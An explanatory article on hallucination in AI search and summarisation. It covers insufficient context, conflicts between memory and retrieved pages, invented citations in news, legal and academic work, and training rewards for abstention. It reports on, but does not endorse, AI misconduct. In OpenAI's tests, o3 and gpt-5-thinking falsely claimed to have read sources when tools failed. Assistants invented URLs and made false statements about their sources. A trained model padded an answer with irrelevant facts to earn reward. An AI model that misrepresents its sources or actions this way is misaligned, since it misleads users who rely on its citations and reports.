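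With s as the share of questions that come with sufficient text, the share of wrong answers overall is

wrong-answer share = s × share wrong with sufficient text + (1 − s) × share wrong with insufficient text

Suppose search finds sufficient text for 60% of questions, and a model answers 10% of those questions wrongly and 40% of the rest wrongly. It then answers 22% wrongly overall. If search found sufficient text for every question, the model would still answer 10% wrongly.

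Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label texts as sufficient or insufficient to answer a question. It labelled 93% of 115 difficult examples correctly. They then tested several models on three sets of questions. FreshQA came with web pages that people had chosen to support the answers. HotPotQA and Musique include questions that require combining facts from several passages. Musique supplies its own passages, but they were insufficient for 55.4% of the questions.

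The models are from 2024, so their scores are outdated. Their behaviour is still relevant to search because all of them abstained less often when given text.

| Model | Abstained without text (%) | Abstained with text (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1 | 52.0 |
| GPT-4o | 34.4 | 31.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100.0 | 18.6 |

Some decrease in abstention is reasonable, because the text makes some questions answerable. But the models also answered many questions that the text didn't contain enough information to answer, and often got them wrong. Joren and colleagues suspect that having any related text makes a model more confident. Claude abstained more than the other two models when the text was insufficient, but it also gave fewer right answers.

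Models also made errors when the supplied text contained enough information to answer the question. The larger models usually answered correctly, but when they failed, they tended to give a wrong answer instead of abstaining. In some of these cases, the model had every fact it needed but combined the facts wrongly or made an arithmetic mistake. In others, the reference answer conflicted with the supplied text, so the model may have read the text correctly. Joren and colleagues could not determine the cause of many of the failures.

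When the text did not contain enough information to answer the question, models were still right 35–62% of the time. Some of these answers were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions, but others combined the text with memory. For example, one question was which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* had played in the series *Married... with Children*. The text listed the film's actresses but not their television roles, so the model had to supply the role from memory. Filling a gap this way is therefore often useful, but the user cannot confirm the result from the page.

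A model that abstained whenever the text was insufficient would lose all of these right answers. Joren and colleagues instead trained a simple classifier that combined the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate of its chance of being right, and the system abstained when the combined score was too low. This raised the share of right answers among attempts by 2–10% for Gemini, GPT and the smaller open model Gemma. The label did not help on Musique for Gemma, which answered only 18.4% of those questions correctly.

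A model with a search tool can also search again when the text is incomplete, an option Joren and colleagues mention but did not test. Newer models do not always use it well. Fan and colleagues' HalluHard test covers four subjects. On one of them, research questions, an estimated 45% of the claims GPT-5.2 made with search cited a real source that did not support them, even though the model could have kept searching.

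### When memory and the page disagree

A model that knows the right answer may still copy a wrong one from a page. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured how often this happens, using 1,294 questions on drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places, each with a document that contained the answer. They first asked a model the question without the document, then changed the answer in the document, by a little or a lot, and asked again with the altered document. They might multiply a dose by 1.5 or 10, or replace a person's name with a similar name or an absurd one.

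The table covers the cases in which exactly one of the two sources was right.

| Right source | Model | Followed the page (%) | Kept its own answer (%) | Gave neither (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | GPT-4o | 60.8 | 32.7 | 6.5 |
| Memory | Claude Opus | 31.3 | 58.5 | 10.2 |
| Page | GPT-4o | 90.3 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| Page | Claude Opus | 90.1 | 4.2 | 5.7 |

When their own answer was wrong and the page was right, GPT-4o and Opus almost always switched to the page's answer. When their own answer was right and the page was wrong, GPT-4o copied the page's error about twice as often as Opus. With the two situations weighted equally, Opus was right 74% of the time and GPT-4o 62%. A model that always copied the page, or always ignored it, would score 50%.

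At least one of the answers that matched neither the model's memory nor the retrieved page was a plain misreading. GPT-4o was asked when Frank Thompson Jr. became chairman of a US House committee. The correct year was 1976. GPT-4o answered 1975 from memory, and 1977 when given a page on which the year had been changed to 1987.

Models were less likely to adopt a value from a page when it was far from their own answer. Without the document, GPT-4o gave the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation as 20 mg. With the document, which gave the correct figure of 30 mg, it answered 30 mg. When Wu and colleagues changed the figure to 45 mg, it answered 45 mg, but when they changed it to 300 mg, it went back to 20 mg. This tendency filters out absurd errors but not moderate ones, which readers are also less likely to notice.

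Models also followed the page more often when they assigned a low probability to their own answer, which is sensible because an uncertain memory is a poor reason to reject a page. Wu and colleagues then gave GPT-4o and Opus four more documents per question, which is closer to a real search. The models copied the false value less often, but they were less accurate overall and gave more answers that matched neither source.

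The 60.8% was measured on false pages that Wu and colleagues created deliberately, so it doesn't show how often GPT-4o would be wrong when searching the web. Most real pages are probably right on simple facts. Suppose a page is right 95% of the time and the model's memory 80% of the time, independently of each other. Then only the page is right on 19% of questions, and only the memory is right on 4%. When exactly one of them is right, it is the page in 83% of cases, so trusting the page is a good general rule.

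The rule becomes harmful when the search results are unreliable, as in the data voids that Guerra and colleagues studied. None of the six models in *ClashEval* wrote a long chain of thought before answering, so its figures do not apply to current reasoning models.

### Vectara's summarisation leaderboard

Summarising is a simpler test of reading because the model receives the whole text and needs nothing else. Vectara, which sells AI systems for searching and summarising business documents, has run a leaderboard based on this test since 2023. The current version uses more than 7,700 articles on subjects such as law, medicine, sport and finance. About half are complex, including technical manuals, and the longest are roughly 24,000 words.

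Vectara tells each model to summarise the article using only the information in it, without inference or outside knowledge. The summary must be at most a fifth as long as the article. Vectara's detection model, HHEM, then gives the summary a score between 0 and 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination:

hallucination rate = summaries scoring below 0.5 ÷ articles summarised

Vectara's hallucination rate excludes articles that a model declines to summarise. Vectara separately publishes the share of articles each model summarised, so that refusing difficult articles cannot improve a model's ranking unnoticed.

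When Vectara launched this version, shortly after the release of Gemini 3 Pro, the small model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3%, while Gemini 3 Pro's was 13.6%. Several other reasoning models were also above 10%, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1. On the older set of 1,000 articles, R1's rate was 14.3%, much higher than DeepSeek-V3's, according to Vectara's *Deepseek R1 hallucinates more than Deepseek V3*.

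The ranking looks different with another checker and other tasks. FaithJudge, which Vectara researchers also helped to develop, is an AI judge that is given human-marked examples of hallucinations. It covers question answering and descriptions of data as well as summaries. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* cites the limitations of existing hallucination detectors as the reason for building it. In the selected results shown in *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro had a hallucination rate of 6.65% and an updated R1 had 9.78%, compared with 15.85% for GPT-4o. The reasoning model o3-mini had a rate of 12.52%, close to the 11.94% for GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model.

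Reasoning models also differ widely. In Cheng and colleagues' test with supplied documents, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored almost twice as high as o3, although both can reason before they answer. Together, the results do not support a general rule that reasoning makes a model less faithful to a text.

Critics often object that Vectara's method counts true background information as an error, such as a note that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. The method also bans inference, so if an article gives only a person's dates of birth and death, a summary that correctly gives their age at death breaks the rules. Reasoning models may make such inferences more readily, which could explain part of their high hallucination rates, but Vectara's totals cannot show whether they do.

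The strict rule makes sense for a company that summarises contracts or medical records, where even a true addition could mislead. It fits web search less well, since a user may welcome true background. Because the rule also counts true additions, Gemini 3 Pro's 13.6% is not the share of its summaries that contain a false statement. A more detailed checker could separate true additions from false ones. Oumi's HallOumi++, for example, labels inferences, common knowledge and lies separately, but Oumi's published totals for AI Overviews do not break down unsupported claims this way.

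Summary length may also affect this leaderboard. Vectara sets a maximum length but no minimum, so a model may get a lower hallucination rate by writing very little. Vectara publishes each model's average summary length as context but does not adjust the rate for it.

### When the search tool returns nothing

In the most extreme case, the model has no page to read. When OpenAI broke the browsing tool, o3 gave deceptive answers in 61% of cases and gpt-5-thinking in 11%.

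OpenAI counts a response as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions, whether or not the answer is correct. Suppose the search for the museum in Port Ellery fails and the model answers that, according to the museum's website, the move took place in 1994. The year is right, but the answer is deceptive because the model never saw the website. If the model instead reports that the search failed and gives 1971 from memory, its answer is wrong but not deceptive. The 61% is therefore not an error rate, though a user who trusts an invented source has no warning that the fact may be wrong too.

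OpenAI found a larger gap when it removed the images from a set of questions about charts. o3 gave a deceptive response 87% of the time and gpt-5-thinking 9%. The models could not recover the missing information, so they should always have said that the image was missing. On programming tasks made impossible by an obstacle such as a missing network connection, the rates were 47% for o3 and 17% for gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI suggests that reinforcement learning can teach this behaviour, because a fallible grader sometimes mistakenly gives a confident answer a high reward.

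Search tools often fail without returning an error message. A paywall may cut an article off after two paragraphs, or the tool may return only a snippet. The model then has some relevant text, similar to the insufficient texts in Joren and colleagues' experiments. OpenAI's test used disabled tools and error codes, so gpt-5-thinking's 11% does not measure how well it would recognise that part of a page was missing.

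## Wrong and invented citations

A reader who doubts an answer can follow its links, but this helps only if the links work and the pages contain the claims. Even a true answer can cite an invented or misdescribed source (a reference failure) or a real source that does not support it (a content failure).

### How a true answer gets a wrong link

A language model can answer a question correctly and still cite a web page that doesn't exist. Suppose it correctly says that the maritime museum in Port Ellery moved in 1994, then writes a link to a source from memory. It generates a web address the same way as any other text, and addresses of news articles tend to follow a pattern, such as the newspaper's name, a date and a few words of the headline. The model can complete this pattern for the local newspaper without having seen an article about the move. The link looks real but leads to an error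 page. Models can make up plausible authors, titles and page numbers for academic papers in the same way.

Some systems add links after the model has written the text, by searching the retrieved pages for ones that resemble each sentence. A sentence saying that a museum moved in 1994 may be linked to a page about the museum's new café, which shares many of the same words but never mentions 1994.

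A citation can also link to a copy of the original article. Newspapers license articles to portals such as Yahoo News, and other sites republish them without permission. The copy may support the claim, but the original publisher loses the credit and the visit, and the copy may lack later corrections.

### Citation precision and recall

Two ratios describe how well an answer's citations support it:

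citation precision = citations that support their claim ÷ all citations

citation recall = claims with at least one supporting citation ÷ all claims

Suppose an answer makes ten claims, six with one link each and four with none. Five of the links lead to pages that support their claims, and the sixth is broken. Citation precision is then 5/6, or 83%, and citation recall is 5/10, or 50%.

A model can raise one ratio at the expense of the other. If it kept only its safest link, precision would rise to 100% and recall would fall to 10%. If it attached three pages to every claim, more claims would probably have support, but many of the links might be useless. Researchers also have to decide which claims need a citation and whether partial support counts, which makes results from different studies hard to compare.

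Neither ratio measures how many of the claims are true. The five supported claims could repeat errors in the linked pages, and all four claims without links could still be accurate. In Oumi's audit, many of the correct AI Overviews contained claims that the linked passages did not support.

Audits of commercial products often count faulty responses instead of faulty citations, which is stricter on long answers.

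### Identifying the source of a news extract

Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested eight AI search tools in February 2025 and published the results the following month in Columbia Journalism Review as *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. They took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave every tool an extract from each article, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, making 1,600 queries in total. They then checked by hand whether each response had the right article, publisher and address.

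Together, the tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Perplexity was wrong on 37% and Grok 3 on 94%. DeepSeek credited the wrong source for 115 of its 200 extracts.

More than half of the responses from Gemini and Grok 3 cited invented or broken URLs, and 154 of Grok 3's citations led to error pages. Grok 3 often made up the URL even when it had identified the article correctly, so its 94% error rate probably includes many responses that were wrong only about the link. The older Grok 2 tended to link to the publisher's homepage rather than the article.

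Other links led to copies of articles. Perplexity Pro, the paid version of Perplexity, cited republished versions for three of the ten *Texas Tribune* extracts, although Perplexity had a partnership with the newspaper. *USA Today* blocked ChatGPT's crawler, the program that collects web pages, but ChatGPT cited a copy of one of its articles on Yahoo News. Agreements between publishers and AI companies did not guarantee accurate citations. ChatGPT identified only one of ten extracts from the *San Francisco Chronicle*, whose owner has a partnership with OpenAI, and gave no link for it.

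ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles but expressed doubt in only 15 of its 200 responses and never declined to answer, so at least 119 of the errors came with no expression of doubt. Perplexity Pro and Grok 3 gave more right answers than the free versions but also more wrong ones, as o3 did compared with o1.

Blocked crawlers explain only part of these results. Ten of the 20 publishers allowed Gemini's crawler, but Gemini gave just one completely correct response. No publisher blocked Microsoft's Copilot, yet it declined more queries than any other tool. Most of the tools guessed when they could not read an article, although they could have declined to answer.

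The task is unusual, as Columbia Journalism Review acknowledges, since people seldom ask a chatbot where a paragraph comes from. A chatbot may also shorten the extract into a query and lose the exact wording that makes the article easy to find. The comparison with ordinary search is lopsided too, because Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar used only extracts for which Google returned the original among its first three results, which guaranteed Google a perfect score by that standard. The test is good evidence that these tools tended to name a wrong source rather than admit failure, but poor evidence of how often links are wrong in everyday answers.

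The researchers ran each query once, although chatbots can respond differently to the same prompt. With 200 queries per tool, chance could shift an error rate by about seven percentage points, which is small compared with the gap between Perplexity and Grok 3.

The results also don't show whether reasoning models cite sources less accurately than other models. DeepSeek and Grok 3 both offered an optional reasoning mode at the time, but the article doesn't report whether it was on. xAI has since replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 and later models, and Google and OpenAI have released several newer generations.

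### Public broadcasters' test of news answers

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran a test closer to normal use for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They based the questions on real searches, such as how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake. In total, 271 journalists rated 2,709 responses without knowing which assistant had written them.

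Forty-five percent of the responses had at least one significant problem, meaning one that could materially affect the reader's understanding or the response's quality. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of responses. These include claims that the cited source does not support, false statements about where information came from, and responses with no direct links. The table gives the percentage of responses with significant problems. The accuracy figures are calculated from the published counts and exclude misquotations.

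| Assistant | Sourcing problem (%) | Accuracy problem (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 72 | 14 |
| ChatGPT | 24 | 20 |
| Copilot | 15 | 18 |
| Perplexity | 15 | 16 |

Gemini had by far the most sourcing problems and the fewest accuracy problems. A user who judged its answers by their links would have distrusted many that were accurate. Gemini also raised the average considerably. Across the other three assistants, 18% of responses had significant sourcing problems.

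Gemini gave no direct link in 42% of its responses. In 54%, it made a claim about its sources that was false or impossible to check, while no other assistant did so in more than 4% of responses. When the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked about the Los Angeles fires, Gemini repeatedly attributed its explanation to CBC News, but none of its five links led there.

The wording of the broadcasters' questions may have encouraged this. Every question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, and the EBU and BBC suggest that Gemini may have said it was doing so when it wasn't. Its rate might be lower without that request, but the other assistants received the same request and rarely responded this way.

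All four assistants had content failures. ChatGPT answered a Swiss broadcaster's question about China's exports with many figures that appeared in neither of its two sources, so the journalist could hardly tell whether they were right. Perplexity told a Georgian broadcaster that the broadcaster's website, 1tv.ge, had no information about Elon Musk making a Nazi salute. It then concluded that, according to the site, he had not made one, although a lack of information there did not show whether he had.

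ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini also invented links, some of them to the broadcasters' own websites. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK worried that readers would think it had removed an article without explanation. About 12% of the responses that contained direct quotes had a significant problem with those quotes.

Answers with many links were not always well supported. In one answer about the Myanmar earthquake, Perplexity listed 19 links but referred to only three of them in the text. If all 19 count as citations, citation precision was at most 16%. The Finnish broadcaster Yle called references that only give an impression of research "ceremonial citations".

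In the EBU study, ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, while Gemini ran on 2.5 Flash, which can reason before it answers. The study does not identify the models behind Copilot and Perplexity. The products also differ in how they search and display sources, so Gemini's bad links are not evidence that reasoning causes bad citations. OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default with a version of GPT-5 by the time the EBU published the study on 21 October 2025.

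During 2025, the share of responses with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51% in the first round of the BBC's own evaluations to 37% in the second. Over the same period, the assistants' refusals, already rare, fell from 3% of questions in the BBC's first round to 0.5% in the larger study.

#### The publishers' interest in the result

Publishers have reasons to want AI search to look unreliable, because it can reduce visits to their websites and many want payment or more control over how AI companies use their work. CBC, one of the participants, is among several Canadian media organisations suing OpenAI. In July 2026, the EBU used the 2025 figures when it called for enforceable accountability from AI companies, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

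This matters more for judging whether a fault is significant than for checking whether a link leads to an error page, which anyone can do. Counting lesser problems as well raises the share of faulty responses from 45% to 81%, so the result depends heavily on which faults the journalists considered significant. Hiding the assistants' names protected the comparison between products, but the journalists could still have been strict with all of them.

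The closest newer test of chatbots' answers about news comes from Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates AI models. It asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok more than 3,100 questions, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. In results from May 2026, nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error. Forum AI also reported that the answers with the strongest-looking citations were the most likely to contain hidden errors. However, it graded the answers with its own AI model, and Anthropic asked to see the underlying data. The questions and grading also differ too much from those in the broadcasters' study to show whether citations had improved.

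Few readers appear to check the sources that chatbots cite. In a survey of 27 markets by the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, 4% of respondents said they always or often clicked from chatbots to original sources, compared with 19% for search engines. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports these figures from 2026. They include people who never use chatbots for news, so the share among users is probably higher, but many wrong citations must still go unnoticed.

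### Medical and legal answers

Checking a citation in a medical answer can require a doctor. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) built SourceCheckup to automate more of this work, and describe it in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*. The system generates medical questions, collects a model's answers and checks whether the cited sources support the statements. Wu and colleagues concluded that models had significant limitations in producing trustworthy medical references, and doctors' independent assessments supported their results.

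Legal research tools should have an advantage because they can retrieve text from a curated collection of laws and court decisions. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested whether this was enough to prevent hallucinations. They wrote more than 200 open-ended legal questions and registered the set before testing the tools, so they could not adjust it to suit the results.

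Researchers counted two kinds of response to legal questions as hallucinations (infoDOCKET, 2024). An incorrect response describes the law wrongly or makes another factual error. A misgrounded response describes the law correctly but cites a source that does not support it. Misgrounded responses can be almost as damaging for a lawyer, because courts expect the authorities cited in a legal argument to support it.

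Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial*, the researchers' own summary of their study, reports hallucination rates of more than 17% for Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI and more than 34% for Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. The published article gives a range of 17% to 33%, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). All the tools made fewer errors than GPT-4, a general-purpose model, so retrieval reduced errors but did not eliminate them. The questions deliberately probed for weaknesses, so the rates may be higher than in routine legal work.

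The results also describe products that have since changed. The study first appeared in May 2024, before OpenAI released o1, so it doesn't cover tools that use newer reasoning models. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) warns against applying the results to current versions for the same reason. However, UNC Law Library cites a 2026 federal appeals court decision, *United States v. Farris*, as an example of continuing hallucinations in legal research systems.

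### Invented cases in court filings

Damien Charlotin, a legal scholar at the business school HEC Paris, maintains a database of court decisions about filings that contained AI hallucinations. In one entry, dated 6 May 2026, a federal court in California imposed a $1,000 penalty on a lawyer who had cited a single invented case. The court also required the lawyer to take further legal training and to send the order to the client and the bar.

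The database has grown quickly:

| Date | Cases worldwide | Cases in the US |
|---|---|---|
| 29 December 2025 | about 712 | – |
| April 2026 | more than 1,300 | about 800 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 1,492 |

The figures come from Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), heise online's *AI hallucinations in court* and Vaquill AI (2026), a legal software company. Courts wrote about 90% of the first 712 decisions in the database in 2025, or fewer than two a day. In 2026, the database grew by roughly five cases a day, both before and after April. The problem is therefore much larger than in 2025, but these totals do not show it accelerating during 2026.

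The totals are also an imperfect measure of how often AI invents cases. Charlotin counts only decisions in which a court dealt with the problem, so the full number of fake citations is necessarily larger, according to his description in beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases*. Judges and opposing lawyers may have become better at spotting fake citations, and publicity may lead more people to report cases to the database. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers and other parties prepared with AI, so nobody can calculate an error rate.

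The database gives little information about which models produced the errors, because its records don't always include the tool used. Some parties may have used a chatbot without search, which would make invented cases much more likely. Others may have used a research tool and failed to read what it retrieved. According to heise online, AI tools also misrepresent real judgments, an error that searching for the case name would not reveal.

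A new court rule described by UNC Law Library requires filers to verify that the authorities they name "exist and are accurately cited". Filers can confirm that a case exists by searching for it, but they have to read it to check that it supports their argument.

### Invented references in research papers

Invented references have also passed academic peer review. GPTZero, which makes AI detection tools, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. Its software flagged references that it could not find on the web or in academic databases, and people checked each one. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses the 100 references that GPTZero judged to be hallucinated. They appeared in 53 papers, or 1.1% of those scanned, and three to five experts had reviewed each of these papers.

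The share of references that are invented is far smaller than the share of papers that contain one. If each paper has 50 references on average, 100 invented ones are about one in 2,400. That is far below the error rates of chatbots, presumably because most authors still choose their references themselves or check what a model suggests. GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding such errors, but other researchers have found them independently.

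*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined all papers from three major conferences on language technology (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP) in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 papers contained at least one reference to a work that does not exist. Most were from 2025, and half were from EMNLP 2025, the most recent conference. More than 100 of those EMNLP papers were in the main programme or its companion volume, so the problem was not confined to smaller workshops.

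In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found fewer cases but used a strict standard. After manual checks, it classified 30 of 464 suspicious references as hallucinated. These came from 14 papers, one of which had seven. At SIGCSE TS, a major conference in the field, the number of hallucinated references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. Those 17 came from only seven publications, so a few careless authors can change the total considerably.

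One of these references gave the title and venue of a real paper, but every listed author was wrong. The names belonged to prominent researchers in the field who had not written any paper together that year. A reviewer who quickly searched for the title would find a real paper and could easily stop without checking the authors.

The same study gives a rough human baseline for invented references, because it found verifiable cases only in the most recent part of its collection. Before chatbots, people misspelled names or copied the wrong year in references, but they seem to have invented whole references very rarely. The timing makes AI the likely cause, though it doesn't show which model an author used or whether the model could search. Search would reduce the risk but not remove it, since some reference failures remained on HalluHard even with search on.

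These audits have no human baseline for content failures. Human authors also cite real papers for claims that the papers do not contain, and the EBU and BBC acknowledge that all media organisations occasionally make errors of the kind they looked for. But their journalists did not rate human-written articles by the same rules. The 15% rate of significant sourcing problems in Copilot and Perplexity responses could therefore be much higher than the rate in ordinary journalism, or only somewhat higher.

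## Training methods that reduce hallucination

A simple outcome reward gives a wrong guess and an abstention the same score, so researchers have tried changing the reward. They have deducted points for wrong answers, checked long answers against web pages, rewarded accurate statements of confidence, and rewarded search models for abstaining when the pages they found did not help. In small open models, most of these changes removed between a third and two-thirds of the errors while only slightly reducing the number of right answers. Only a few of the experiments used models with 30 billion parameters or more.

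### Deducting points for wrong answers

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave a model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. With these values, answering earns a higher average score than abstaining when the model has more than a 50% chance of being right.

The training used DeepSeek's method, which compares several attempts at the same question and makes the above-average ones more probable. A right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. If 16 attempts include 4 right answers, 8 wrong ones and 4 abstentions, the average reward is −0.25, so the abstentions are above average and training encourages them. With 8 right answers, 4 wrong ones and 4 abstentions, the average is +0.25 and training discourages abstention. The model should therefore learn to abstain on questions where its wrong attempts outnumber its right ones.

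For comparison, they trained the same model with a two-way reward, which gave −1 for both abstentions and wrong answers. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions. The abstentions were calculated from the other two columns.

| Source of facts | Training | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | none | 40.1 | 44.5 | 15.4 |
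| Memory | two-way reward | 42.8 | 57.2 | 0.0 |
| Memory | three-way reward | 38.7 | 16.3 | 45.0 |
| Retrieved documents | none | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 |
| Retrieved documents | two-way reward | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 |
| Retrieved documents | three-way reward | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |

When the model answered from memory, the two-way reward produced the same pattern as the change from o1 to o3. The model stopped abstaining and, per 100 questions, gave about 3 more right answers and 13 more wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues' theory of guessing had lacked this kind of training experiment, though the models tested are far smaller than o3.

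With retrieved documents, the model trained with the three-way reward gave 20 fewer wrong answers and 4 fewer right answers per 100 questions than the model trained with the two-way reward. On the hardest questions, which almost no method answered correctly, the three-way model abstained 84.5% of the time, while the two-way model gave wrong answers to nearly all of them.

The method also worked on larger models. With documents, this training reduced wrong answers from 27.1% to 18.2% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 26.4% to 17.3% for Llama-3.3-70B.

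Training on factual questions did not harm performance in mathematics. On a set of school problems, the 8-billion-parameter Llama's accuracy rose from 83.0% to 84.6%, and it abstained on only 2.7% of them. An older method collects the questions a model fails in all of 256 attempts and trains the model to imitate the reply "I don't know" on them. After this training, the model abstained on 91.3% of the same problems.

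Wei, Yang and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. If that reward is r and the rewards for right and wrong answers are unchanged, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right exceeds (1 + r) ÷ 2.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold (%) | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25 | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 50 | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
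| 0.5 | 75 | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

Raising the reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0 reduced wrong answers by more than seven per 100 questions and right answers by about one. Raising it further to 0.5 reduced wrong answers by fewer than four more and right answers by another six. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that moderate rewards for abstaining can greatly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

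### Models that learn to abstain on everything

A poor grader can make this kind of training fail. When Wei, Yang and colleagues replaced the language model that graded the answers with a simple rule, the trained model gave almost no correct answers and abstained on about 96% of the questions. A simple rule probably rejects many correct answers because of their wording, so the model gets less reward for answering than it should.

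Training can also collapse even with a good grader. Early in training, a weak model gets most questions wrong, so abstaining earns a higher reward than answering. Once the model abstains on every attempt at a question, all the attempts earn the same reward, and the model can't learn from comparing them. *KARL* (2026) calls this an "abstention trap". TruthRL may have avoided it because its models already answered a fair share of the training questions correctly.

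A fixed penalty also fits only one kind of use, since someone checking a drug dose needs more certainty than someone settling a pub quiz. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trained a model to follow a target stated in the prompt. If the user asks for an accuracy of at least p among the answers given, a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer

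−p ÷ (1 − p)

A target of 50% gives a penalty of 1 point, and a target of 90% gives a penalty of 9. An earlier attempt with the same rewards failed because the model behaved almost identically regardless of the target.

He and colleagues trace this failure to the advantage formula, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If 8 of 16 attempts are wrong and the other 8 abstain, a penalty of 1 gives an average reward of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so each abstention gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong answer −1. A penalty of 9 gives an average of −4.5 and a standard deviation of 4.5, so the advantages are the same. The size of the penalty matters only when the attempts include all three of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, which happened rarely.

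They therefore subtracted the average but did not divide by the standard deviation. This created a new problem, because a target of 99% carries a penalty of 99 points and a few such questions could dominate the training. To prevent this, they multiplied all three rewards by

(1 − p)ᵇ

and raised b gradually from 0 to 1 during training. At the end, a target of 90% gives 0.1 for a right answer and −0.9 for a wrong one. The ratio is still 1 to 9, so the threshold stays at 90%.

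With this method, as the accuracy target rose from 10% to 90%, Qwen3-4B's average abstention rate over eight benchmarks rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. Accuracy at the 90% target thus fell short by about 9 percentage points on average, so setting a target does not guarantee that accuracy. He and colleagues trained the model on equal numbers of mathematical and factual questions, and report that it largely kept the general abilities of a model trained with an ordinary outcome reward. They found the same for a 30-billion-parameter model.

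### Checking long answers against web pages

A biography or an explanation has no single reference answer, so the reward has to come from checking its claims. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used VeriScore, a grader that splits an answer into claims and searches Google for support for each one. It originally took about two minutes per answer, which is too slow for training. They cut this to less than five seconds by running its steps in parallel.

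The simplest reward is precision, the share of claims that are supported. Suppose a user asks about an immigration lawyer. One answer makes 9 claims, all true, and another makes 30 claims, of which 26 are true. The short answer has a precision of 100% and the long one 87%, so this reward favours the short answer, even though the long one has almost three times as many true claims. An answer with only one safe claim would also have a precision of 100%.

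A reward for detail helps, but a model can earn it with irrelevant facts. In an early experiment, a model was asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" It answered that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues therefore combined three terms:

reward = F ÷ (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × J

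F is the number of supported claims and T is the number of all claims. J is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to the original model's answer, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set the importance of detail and relevance. The table applies the formula to the two answers about the lawyer, with both weights at 0.1 and a natural logarithm. It assumes that the long answer is long because it includes general facts about immigration law, so J is 1 only for the short answer.

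| Terms included | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Precision and detail | 1.13 | 1.17 |
| Precision, detail and relevance | 1.23 | 1.17 |

Adding the detail term puts the long answer ahead, and adding the relevance term puts it behind again. If the long answer had stayed on topic and the judge had also preferred it, it would have scored 1.27 and stayed ahead.

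The researchers first trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to imitate the most precise of ten sample answers to each question, then trained it with different versions of this reward. The results below are averages over six sets of long-answer questions. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred (%) |
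|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

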